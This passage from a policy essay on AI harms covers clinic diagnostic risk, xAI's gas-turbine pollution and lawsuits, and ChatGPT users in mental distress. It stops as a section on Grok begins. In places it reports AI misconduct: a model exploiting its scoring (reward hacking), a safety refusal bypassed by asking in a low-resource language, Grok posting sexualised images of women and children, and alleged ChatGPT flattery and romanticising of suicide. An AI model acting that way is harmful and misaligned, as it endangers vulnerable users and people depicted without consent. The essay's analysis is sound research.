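AI companies could make a similar mistake in healthcare. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million project to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal health coverage.

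Suppose staff at a hospital and a clinic use the same model to help with diagnosis. The figures below are invented.

| | Well-staffed hospital | Understaffed clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard: how often the model misses a dangerous infection | 1 in 1,000 patients | 1 in 1,000 patients |
| Vulnerability: share of these errors that staff fail to catch | 10% | 50% |
| Exposure: share of patients for whom staff use the model | 20% | 80% |
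| Patients harmed per 100,000 | 2 | 40 |

A test of the model alone would show the same error rate in both places, even though the clinic's patients are 20 times as likely to be harmed. In practice the error rate might also differ, because only around 1% of the world's health data comes from African countries.

The example leaves out the patients whom the model helps. A clinic with too few nurses has the most to gain from a good diagnostic tool, so a higher risk of harm is a reason to test the tool with the clinic's actual staff and equipment, but not necessarily to withhold it. If a nurse has come to rely on the model, for instance, the tests should cover what happens when the power fails.

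Ireri and colleagues recommend system-theoretic process analysis, a method from safety engineering, for places where institutions are weak. Analysts map how people, machines and regulators control one another and look for ways that control could fail. For example, a slow internet connection might prevent a supervisor from stopping an AI agent in time. A safer design wouldn't rely on the supervisor to intervene.

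### Sudden harm that needs AI

Ireri and colleagues narrow their definition with two further tests. The first, a "but for" test borrowed from law, requires that the harm would not have reached the threshold without frontier AI. They set this high bar so that researchers concentrate on risks where AI is the main cause and where changing the AI would prevent the most harm.

This test includes some old dangers that AI makes worse. Ireri and colleagues give the example of content written to inflame a local ethnic conflict, which could spread by radio, text message or word of mouth to people who have never used AI. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, so the African proposal covers more people than OpenAI's framework does in this case.

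Read literally, however, the test can exclude people who are already in danger. If a conflict would have killed 900 people and AI-written propaganda raised the toll to 2,100, the case would pass the test because AI pushed the toll past 2,000. If the conflict would have killed 2,500 people anyway and the propaganda again added 1,200 deaths, the case would fail because the toll would have passed 2,000 without AI. Counting only the extra deaths would solve this problem.

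Under the second test, suddenness, harm counts if it breaks with what came before and arrives too quickly for people and governments to cope in their usual ways. Ireri and colleagues assume that slower harm is easier to manage and recover from. They would treat 1,000 deaths over a decade as a societal impact of AI, which requires different methods of study. But they allow harm to build up over months, so their definition is broader than California's, which requires a single incident.

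This test could still leave out a lot of harm, as the invented clinic shows. If 1,000 such clinics each treated 5,000 patients a year, the model's errors would harm 2,000 people annually, but only two at each clinic. People might not notice any change from previous years. The "but for" test would also be hard to meet, since overworked nurses would have missed some of the infections without the model.

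The assumption that slow harm is easier to manage is also doubtful in the places Ireri and colleagues are most concerned about. Slow harm is easier to manage only if someone notices it and has the means to stop it. Ireri and colleagues warn that weak governments often can't put safeguards in place even after identifying a risk.

Other work on AI safety in Africa takes a broader view. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), which shares at least two authors with the paper by Ireri and colleagues, lists large-scale disruption of labour markets among the continent's AI safety risks. It recommends policy centred on the human rights of the people most vulnerable to AI's social and economic effects. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), an analysis of African AI policy, found that the safety content was uneven and overwhelmingly about near-term concerns. A company that adopted the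 5% threshold and the suddenness test would therefore still leave out much of what African policymakers worry about.

### Whether misalignment differs in Africa

Ireri and colleagues think misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what people intended, is unlikely to take a distinct form in Africa. Developers everywhere use the same basic model designs and the same mathematical methods to train them. A model that learns to exploit a flaw in how its developers score it can do so in any country.

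Data vary more between places, because African languages, values and living conditions differ from those in most training data. But Ireri and colleagues regard the resulting failures as examples of a general problem, that models behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those of their training. They expect African conditions to expose such failures more often than to create new kinds. For example, a model might refuse to help make a toxic agent when asked in English but comply in a language that was rare in its training data.

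Their case rests on theory, not on experiments comparing models across countries. It is plausible as an account of what causes misalignment, but the consequences could still differ greatly between countries. They note that releasing a toxic agent would be especially dangerous where health services are already strained. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, likewise expect the risks of advanced AI to have disproportionately severe effects on Africa.

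## xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

An AI model can harm people before anyone uses it, because training it takes a lot of electricity, and generating that electricity can pollute the air. xAI generates much of its power in the Memphis area with its own gas turbines, which are close to several largely Black neighbourhoods. The tools of environmental justice apply literally to an AI company in this case, since the hazard is air pollution and the people exposed to it live nearby.

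### The first turbines, near Boxtown

xAI opened its first large data centre, Colossus 1, in South Memphis in 2024. It is near Boxtown, a predominantly Black community where the median income is $37,000, according to TIME. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which the civil rights organisation filed in a later lawsuit against xAI, puts the number of gas turbines there at 16 by August 2024 and 35 by the end of March 2025. The 35 could generate about 421 megawatts, and xAI had no air permit for any of them.

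According to *Wiki/Primary documents*, an unsigned collection of records on the dispute, the local regulator had accepted that large turbines could count as "nonroad engines", which don't need a permit before construction. Residents and campaigners held public meetings and wrote hundreds of letters. Patrick Anderson of the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a non-profit that represents the NAACP, had hoped the county health department would step in, but "that never happened", he said in Truthdig's *Thermal drone footage shows Musk's AI power plant flouting clean air regulations*.

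*xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35* (Owen, 2026), drawing on a CNBC film, reports that an xAI subsidiary eventually received a permit for 15 turbines. The permit limits emissions of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the airways and help to form smog, to 87 tons a year. The unsigned collection puts the potential emissions of the original 35 turbines at 1,000 to 2,100 tons. If those figures are roughly right, the permit made a large difference, but only after the turbines had been running for months.

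### From three turbines to 69

xAI's second data centre, Colossus 2, is in the Whitehaven district of Memphis, just north of the state line. Its main power plant is about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. The grid couldn't supply enough electricity on the company's timetable, so xAI brought in portable turbines, as Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, explained. (SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026 and now calls the business SpaceXAI.)

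On 25 July 2025, xAI told Mississippi's environmental regulator that it could run the turbines without permits. The regulator agreed four days later, provided that each turbine stayed on a trailer and left within 12 months. The first three arrived on 1 August. There were 18 by October and at least 27 by early January 2026. The regulator counted 46 in May, according to Gizmodo's *xAI Got Sued Over Its Gas Turbines*, and 69 by July, when the plant's capacity had reached about 1,775 megawatts.

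The regulator's reasoning is a small example of what can go wrong when officials assess hazards one at a time. Under federal law, a plant of this kind is a major source of pollution if it could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could together emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That is nearly seven times the threshold, though the average per turbine is only 63 tons. The 12-month condition has a similar weakness, because a company could keep a power plant running indefinitely by replacing each trailer shortly before its 12 months are up.

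In March 2026, Mississippi issued a permit for a separate plant on the same site, with 41 turbines of different models. It allows 1,200 megawatts of capacity and about 423 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or 0.35 tons per megawatt. The 27 earlier turbines, which the permit doesn't cover, could emit 3.4 tons per megawatt, almost ten times as much. This fits the NAACP's claim that the best available controls could cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 90% or more from the turbines that lack them.

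Campaigners also opposed the new permit. The NAACP (2026) accused the regulator of ignoring residents' concerns, and in April SELC appealed on behalf of the NAACP and two local groups (NAACP, 2026). The complaint quotes emails between federal and state officials that refer to a "rush to get this permit finalized".

People near the plant also complain about noise, which an air permit doesn't address. Taylor Logsdon bought a $79,000 house in the Colonial Hills neighbourhood of Southaven about 11 years ago. She told Gaffney that the turbines keep her children awake and that the family couldn't afford to move. Her husband earns $21 an hour as a landscaper, and their mortgage costs about $500 a month. xAI built a $7 million sound wall, but Gaffney could still hear a constant drone. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported that residents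 have brought a separate class action over the noise.

### The lawsuit and the federal government

The NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. The Act lets citizens sue a polluter when regulators don't. The NAACP asked the court to stop the turbines until xAI had permits, order pollution controls and impose civil penalties.

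xAI replied that the turbines were mobile and therefore exempt, and that it had relied on the regulator's letter. It also argued that the NAACP had no right to sue and that such citizen suits were unconstitutional. Mississippi's government defended the company, arguing that the case threatened its own ability to regulate the environment, as Hardiman, in *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk's Southaven turbines*, reported.

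In June the US Department of Justice asked to join the case and end it, arguing that cutting off the power to Colossus 2 would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official swore that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. xAI later told an appeals court that the American military relied on Grok "for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). Officials used a similar argument for the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, another project with national benefits and local burdens.

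The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ruled in January that turbines of this kind need permits before they can run, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, which also represents the NAACP. But in July the EPA's administrator backed the attempt to end the lawsuit (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026, *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*). The two positions are legally compatible, because one concerns what the law requires and the other who may enforce it, but that distinction would have been little comfort to someone living beside the plant.

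On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown allowed the government to join the case but not to dismiss it (The Dispute Index, 2026, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*). On 30 October, she also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case, finding that the turbines were not "mobile sources" and that the state regulator's view didn't bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

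These rulings removed xAI's main defence but didn't settle whether it had broken the law. The government still opposes the suit, and on 23 October it asked Brown to declare that the case can't proceed over its objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026).

### Emissions, air quality and health

Nearly all the published figures on the turbines' pollution are estimates of what they could emit, not measurements of what they do emit.

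| Estimate | Turbines covered | Nitrogen oxides (tons a year) | Carbon monoxide (tons a year) | Formaldehyde (tons a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAACP, April 2026 | 27 | 1,700 | 580 | 19 |
| Reuters, July 2026 | About half of 59 | 2,500 | 4,000 | 22 |

The Reuters figures come from Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's Colossus 2 data center installed 59 natural gas turbines*. The two estimates cover similar numbers of turbines and give similar figures for formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. Their carbon monoxide figures differ almost sevenfold, probably because they rest on different assumptions about turbine models or pollution controls. *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, from Tom's Hardware, reports more recent allegations that the plant emits over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The plant's emissions are far above the 250-ton limit on any of these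 estimates.

Emissions data describe the hazard, but measuring exposure requires studying the air people breathe. At TIME's request, a team at the University of Tennessee analysed satellite data and found that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide around Colossus 1 had risen by 79% since xAI arrived. The City of Memphis paid for its own tests in June 2025 and reported no dangerous levels of the ten pollutants it measured. SELC objected that the tests had left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog.

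These findings are compatible. A pollutant's peak can rise sharply and still be below a dangerous level, and two days of tests on the ground can easily miss a peak. Neither study shows how much illness the turbines have caused.

Before the Southaven plant had a permit, SELC commissioned the environmental health scientist Michael Cork to model it with 41 turbines. Oil & Gas Watch's *Natural gas power grab for Musk AI data center in Memphis* reported his estimate that the plant could cause up to $44 million a year in health damage. His model projected more fine particles as far away as Germantown, a suburb east of Memphis. The figure is best treated as a high estimate, because SELC represents one of the parties and $44 million is the top of a range. But it covers the plant as it would be permitted, not the unpermitted turbines, which could emit far more nitrogen oxides per megawatt.

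An annual cost of $44 million would be less than $44 a person if spread evenly over the Memphis area's population of more than a million, but in practice it would fall mainly on people who became ill. At that rate, the total would take about 4,500 years to reach $200 billion, the lowest reasonable reading of OpenAI's economic threshold for severe harm.

### A permit and a cumulative assessment

The area already had bad air. In 2024, the American Lung Association gave an F for ozone to both DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, and Shelby County, which includes Memphis. The Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America has called Memphis an asthma capital because of its high rates of emergency visits and deaths. Oil & Gas Watch reported that Boxtown's cancer risk is four times the national average, a figure from modelling rather than a count of patients.

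An air permit takes some of this into account, though less than a cumulative impact assessment would. The applicant for a major plant must show through modelling that the plant won't push pollution above federal standards, so existing ozone matters. But DeSoto County officially meets the ozone standard, even though the NAACP says monitors have recorded levels above it for several years.

| Fact about the area | Air permit | Cumulative assessment |
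|---|---|---|
| What the new turbines could emit | Counts, pollutant by pollutant | Counts as one part of the total |
| Existing ozone | Counts towards the federal standard | Counts, whatever the county's official status |
| Boxtown's cancer risk from other industry | Mostly doesn't count | Counts |
| High rates of asthma | Reflected only in national standards | Makes the same pollution weigh more |
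| Low incomes | Don't count | Make the same pollution weigh more |
| Noise from the turbines | Doesn't count | Could count |

If xAI had applied for permits before installing anything, regulators could have approved both plants, one in each state, provided that each met its own limits and had suitable controls. Someone assessing cumulative impacts would have asked how much the two plants, less than ten miles apart, would add to the other pollution in South Memphis, and might have recommended stricter limits, another site, or waiting for grid power. Somebody would still have had to decide how much extra pollution was too much.

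Stanciuc (2026) reported in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* that Southaven's population is about 39% Black, but about 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the plant are Black. An assessor who looked only at Southaven would miss most of this disparity. Tennessee residents breathe some of the exhaust but don't vote for the Mississippi politicians whose officials exempted the turbines.

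A five-mile circle is still a crude way to measure how exposure differs between groups, because wind and weather determine where pollution goes. Smog often forms some distance from its source, and Cork's results suggest that some of the particles reach richer suburbs. Researchers could get a better measure by calculating each group's mean exposure from modelled pollution.

### Jobs, taxes and the national picture

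Memphis officials promoted Colossus as a source of jobs and about $30 million a year in tax revenue, according to illuminem's summary of a CNN report. That would benefit a city with many poor residents, but the revenue can't simply be subtracted from Cork's $44 million health estimate, because the tax figure is a promise about a data centre in Tennessee and the health figure is a projection for a power plant in Mississippi. The money would also go into public budgets, so a family whose child developed asthma might receive none of it unless the company or city chose to compensate neighbours directly.

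Most data centres buy their electricity from the grid, so much of their pollution comes from power plants elsewhere. *The Unpaid Toll* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) estimated who bears this pollution across the United States. It added up emissions from backup generators, power plants and chip factories, then used COBRA, an EPA model that estimates how emissions from one place change the air in each county, how much illness and death would follow, and what these would cost.

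The original version of the paper projected that data centres could cost the public more than $20 billion a year in health damage by 2030. The cost per household was about 200 times as high in the worst-affected county as in the least affected, and the worst-affected counties tended to be poorer. These figures are all modelled, and nobody can trace an individual's asthma attack to a data centre's electricity use. The projection also depends on how fast data centres grow and how clean their electricity is.

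County figures can also obscure differences in exposure within a county. Boxtown and Germantown are both in Shelby County, so a county average would treat their residents as equally exposed. The estimates are therefore better for showing that data centres harm distant communities than for identifying the neighbourhoods harmed most. With on-site turbines such as xAI's, part of the harm falls on people who live near the data centre.

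The problem is likely to grow. Data centres use 4% to 5% of US electricity, and the Electric Power Research Institute projects that their share could reach 9% to 17% by 2030, according to Gaffney.

### Whether a safety framework should cover pollution

xAI's safety framework of August 2025 dealt with malicious use and loss of control, so the turbines were outside it. There is a strong case for leaving them to environmental law. Exhaust from a gas turbine is equally harmful whether it powers a chatbot or a steel mill, and environmental regulators know far more about it than AI safety researchers do. The law already has numerical limits and penalties. It also gives neighbours a right to sue, which no safety framework does.

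A capability threshold would be a poor tool for limiting pollution because it depends on what a model can do, whereas pollution depends on how much electricity the company uses and where it comes from. Two companies with equally capable models could cause very different amounts of asthma if one used wind power and the other used gas turbines without modern pollution controls.

But relying on environmental law makes sense only if the law works in time. In Memphis, xAI ran turbines for months before it had a permit. In Southaven, the state exempted the turbines and the federal government tried to stop the NAACP from suing. By the time Brown refused to dismiss the case, almost 15 months had passed since the first turbines arrived, and the number had risen from three to at least 69. The lawsuit may still force xAI to install controls or pay penalties, but it can't undo people's exposure to the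 pollution so far.

The penalties may also be too small to deter a company in a hurry. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation. Gaffney cites an estimate by the energy-data firm Cleanview that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. For the first 27 turbines, the calculation at the lower figure would be:

- Yearly revenue = 495 megawatts × $10 million = $4.95 billion
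- Daily revenue = $4.95 billion ÷ 365 ≈ $13.6 million
- Maximum penalty for one violation = $124,426 ÷ $13.6 million ≈ 0.9% of daily revenue

If the court treated each of the NAACP's three claims as one continuing violation, the penalty could reach about 2.7% of xAI's daily revenue. xAI's actual revenue may be quite different, and the court could count more violations. An order to shut down the turbines would cost xAI much more than the fines, which is probably why the two sides have fought so hard over whether the case can proceed.

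Some of these failures are reasons to improve environmental law. Regulators could count all the turbines on a site together, and neighbouring states could assess shared pollution jointly. The court's rulings also suggest that citizens can sometimes correct a regulator's mistake. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* that a ruling for the plaintiffs would confirm that a state agency's approval doesn't necessarily prevent a private lawsuit.

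An AI company could still make a useful commitment, because it chooses the site and the power supply before regulators or courts get involved. It could promise to install the best available controls before running any turbine, with or without a permit, and to publish its emissions and their expected effects on each neighbourhood. A promise to obey the law would not be enough, since xAI argued that it was already doing so. Putting the commitment in a safety framework rather than a separate environmental policy might give it more legal force, because California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework. The risk of a fine might also make companies less willing to include it.

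The main drawback of such a promise would be delay, because selective catalytic reduction, which removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust of some of xAI's turbines, takes time to install. AI companies already accept that a dangerous capability can justify delaying a model. Deciding to wait for pollution controls would usually be simpler, since engineers know how to build them and what they do.

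## ChatGPT users in mental distress

Unlike people harmed by a gas turbine, who mostly live near it, ChatGPT's users are all over the world, and there are so many of them that a very large number of people in danger can be a tiny share of the total. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI called such conversations "extremely rare". The percentage is small, but ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025), so it amounts to about 1.2 million people.

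### A small percentage of 800 million

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for three kinds of distress. One of these, emotional reliance, is an attachment to ChatGPT that harms a person's relationships or well-being, or interferes with their obligations.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
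| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows add up to 2.96 million people, but some users appear in more than one row, so the total is between 1.2 million and 2.96 million. The 0.15% of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the 0.05% of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* describes the 1.2 million as everyone who talks to ChatGPT about suicidal ideation, but that group is probably larger.

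OpenAI doesn't appear to have published newer estimates. At the same rate, every additional 100 million weekly users would add 150,000 people with signs of suicidal planning. The yearly total would be higher than the weekly one, because different people are in crisis in different weeks.

Even a rare fault can cause many deaths when a chatbot is used as widely as ChatGPT. Suppose, for illustration, that ChatGPT's replies led to one death each week for every 100,000 users who showed signs of suicidal planning. Among 1.2 million such users, there would be 12 deaths a week, or about 620 a year. A chatbot with the same fault but only 100,000 weekly users would have about 150 people at risk and one death roughly every 13 years, so its maker would probably never notice the fault.

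### What the estimates can't show

To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation, and mental health experts reviewed its definitions. OpenAI then looked for those signs in real conversations. It warned that the numbers could change materially as its methods improved, because these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly affect the estimates.

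OpenAI also accepted some false positives to catch more real cases. Suppose 400,000 users really had signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A system that caught 80% of them would flag 320,000. If it also wrongly flagged 3 in every 10,000 other users, it would flag about 240,000 more. The total would match OpenAI's estimate of 560,000, but 43% of those flagged would be false alarms, and the system would have missed 80,000 real cases.

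Even a perfect count wouldn't show that ChatGPT had caused anyone's distress. Many people would have been suicidal without it, and some turn to a chatbot because they already are. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who didn't use it. The effect could also be positive. If the faulty chatbot in the example prevented two deaths for every one it caused, it would save 12 lives a week on balance, but 12 people would still die because of it.

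### Trials and surveys

Randomised trials are better evidence of cause and effect. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) gave 106 adults four weeks of access to Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, and put another 104 on a waiting list. All had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. Depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it. This is a substantial benefit, but the researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, whereas ChatGPT is a general-purpose product that most people use unsupervised.

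In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or voice, for personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used it longer each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and to socialise less. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the reverse. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

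Both trials studied adults, although several of the lawsuits against OpenAI concern teenagers. The evidence on younger people comes mostly from surveys. McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that 13% had used generative AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. About 93% of those users said the advice had helped. The survey didn't measure whether it had, and it couldn't include anyone who had died.

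### The lawsuits

San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, coordinated 12 lawsuits against OpenAI from across California. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) highlighted two of the best-known cases, which concern the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager from Orange County, and a murder-suicide in which Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself. The number of coordinated cases had reached 33 by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

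The plaintiffs who asked for coordination allege that ChatGPT's design made people psychologically dependent on it, through its memory for intimate details, imitation of human empathy, flattery and round-the-clock availability. They also say that OpenAI released it without reasonable safety testing and didn't warn users of the dangers.

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, which would exempt it from the stricter standards of product liability law. Whether ChatGPT is a product was still central to the litigation in December. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers only in August, so the cases seem to be at a fairly early stage. In a separate federal case, a judge ruled in April that the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself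 could proceed with its suit, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025).

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states' main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. This could be easier to prove than the families' claims, because a state might show that OpenAI misled its customers without showing that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

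The claims in these suits are allegations, and the users involved are not a representative sample. A family can sue only if it finds out about the conversations and can get a lawyer, and some bereaved families may never learn that a chatbot was involved. One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and continued the conversation after he expressed suicidal thoughts. They waited three months for information while Lebanese police investigated his devices, and eventually found American lawyers.

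### Changes to ChatGPT

Before publishing its estimates, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and began sending sensitive conversations to safer models. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 responses from the updated GPT-5 and earlier models, and automated tests compared the updated GPT-5 with the previous version.

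| Subject | Fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, according to experts | Previous GPT-5, automated score | Updated GPT-5, automated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The automated scores probably exaggerate the improvement. As OpenAI explained in its addendum to the GPT-5 system card, it built the tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models didn't handle well, so the previous model was bound to score poorly. The experts' ratings are less open to this objection, though the experts agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

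OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm in ordinary use had fallen by 65%, but it didn't give the starting rate, which is needed to work out how many people still receive them. If 10% of the 1.2 million people had previously received a bad response each week, the number would have dropped from 120,000 to 42,000. If the rate had been 1%, it would have dropped from 12,000 to 4,200.

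OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, while it faced lawsuits over young people who were harmed or died, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). Less than two months later, the child safety group Common Sense Media tested it and found that it failed in five key areas, according to Bonifacic's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026).

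### Applying OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI tracks a harm under its Preparedness Framework only if the harm passes all five of the framework's tests. OpenAI hasn't published an assessment of whether mental distress passes them, so the verdicts below are interpretations of the framework's wording.

| Test | Suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes | Arguable |
| Measurable | Arguable | Arguable |
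| Severe | Arguable | Fails |
| Net new | Arguable | Arguable |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Passes | Mostly fails |

A harm counts as **plausible** if there is an identifiable path to it, and the test does not require proof that anyone has followed that path. Such a path to suicide is easy to describe. A user in despair could return to ChatGPT every night, find that it agrees life is hopeless, and act on that. Thousands of deaths would require only that this happen to many people. The path from emotional reliance to death or grave injury is longer and less certain.

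**Measurable.** OpenAI already tests how its models respond to people in distress, but those tests measure behaviour, and the framework requires tests of capability. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4o and gave fewer undesired responses, so a threshold based on capability could wrongly treat GPT-5 as the riskier model. However, OpenAI defines two of the framework's research categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, partly by a model's "propensity" to behave in a certain way, and it could treat harmful responses to distressed users similarly.

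The framework sets no time limit for reaching the thousands of deaths or grave injuries that count as **severe**. In the invented example of 12 deaths a week, the total would pass 2,000 after a little over three years. Nobody knows how many deaths, if any, ChatGPT has actually caused, and 33 lawsuits are far too few to establish thousands. Emotional reliance alone doesn't kill or gravely injure people, although it might make other dangers worse.

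Whether these harms are **net new** depends on whether OpenAI looks at the death or at how it came about. Suicide and psychosis were common long before 2021, and people could already find websites that encouraged self-harm. But they couldn't find a fluent AI companion that remembered their secrets and answered at any hour, at little or no cost. The test also allows for harm that is new in scale or cost, which helps the case for including these harms.

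On a plain reading, suicide meets the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, because death is irremediable. Unhealthy attachment to a chatbot may not meet it, since most people can recover, at least if they get help.

Suicide therefore doesn't clearly fail any of the tests, but three are arguable, and OpenAI could reasonably exclude it on those grounds. For now, it would fit better in one of the framework's research categories.

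OpenAI's other safety document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is no more likely to cover the harm. Its examples of harmful manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, although its definition, the "strategic distortion of human behavior", sounds broad enough to include a chatbot that fosters dependence. Its example of severe harm is also a single incident, which is a poor match for separate suicides.

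### Repeated exposure, vulnerability and lack of care

A cumulative impact assessment would consider how often people in distress use ChatGPT, how vulnerable they already are, and what other help they have. An average error rate leaves out all three. If ChatGPT gave a dangerous answer in 1 of every 1,000 conversations about suicide, that rate would not show how the risk differed between two users.

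| | User with support | Isolated user |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide in a year | 2 | 200 |
| Chance of at least one dangerous answer | 0.2% | 18% |
| Chance that nobody notices and helps | 20% | 100% |
| Chance of a dangerous answer without help | 0.04% | 18% |

The second user's risk is about 450 times the first's, though the model is equally reliable for both. (The calculation treats every conversation as independent. In reality, a model that remembers earlier conversations might repeat the same mistake.)

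The same answer is also more likely to harm some people than others. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a case in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. A reply that a healthy person would find merely odd could be dangerous to someone in a manic episode. California multiplies pollution by vulnerability for the same reason. However, no study has yet measured how much more harmful a bad answer is to someone with a given illness.

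Access to care varies widely between countries. In their petition to San Francisco Superior Court, the plaintiffs cite OpenAI's figures for August 2025, when ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, 67.7 million of them in the United States. More than 90% of users were therefore in other countries. An American whom ChatGPT refers to the 988 crisis line can reach someone at any hour, but many countries have no equivalent. People without a therapist or a hotline, like patients at understaffed clinics, may also gain the most from a good chatbot.

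OpenAI's published estimates don't break users down by age, country or medical history, and they give little information about repeated exposure. If users with signs of emotional reliance sent as many messages as everyone else, about a fifth of their messages would show those signs (0.03% of all messages ÷ 0.15% of users). If they sent five times as many, it would be about 4%. OpenAI could resolve this uncertainty by publishing how many messages these users send and for how many weeks the signs persist.

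Medical history is harder to collect, because OpenAI would have to ask people about their illnesses or infer them from private conversations. Many users would object, with good reason. Studies of consenting patients would be less intrusive but would probably miss the most isolated people.

### Whether distress can delay a model

OpenAI tracks this harm mainly through the tests in its system cards. It had long tested how models handle suicide and self-harm, and in October 2025 it added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the standard tests for new models. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will also publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. OpenAI could update the estimates there, but it has warned that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones.

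None of this obliges OpenAI to delay a model, because the company has published no score on these tests that would require a delay. The Critical threshold for cyberattacks did require OpenAI to delay Astra. A court might eventually force OpenAI to change ChatGPT, but only after people had used it for years.

OpenAI could set a minimum standard without adding mental distress to its safety framework. For example, it could refuse to release any model that handled suicidal users worse than the current one, and set an absolute limit on dangerous answers so that a poor model couldn't become the benchmark. It already runs the tests before release, so the added burden would mostly be an occasional delay. The limit would have to account for people the model helps, because a chatbot that refused to discuss suicide at all would give no dangerous answers but might leave someone with nobody to talk to.

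## Grok's sexualised images of women and children

xAI's chatbot Grok could harm people who had never used it. Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to undress women and children in ordinary photographs, and it posted the results in public. Humiliation of this kind rarely appears in counts of deaths or economic damage, but researchers can still estimate how unequally it fell on women and men.

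### Nine days on X

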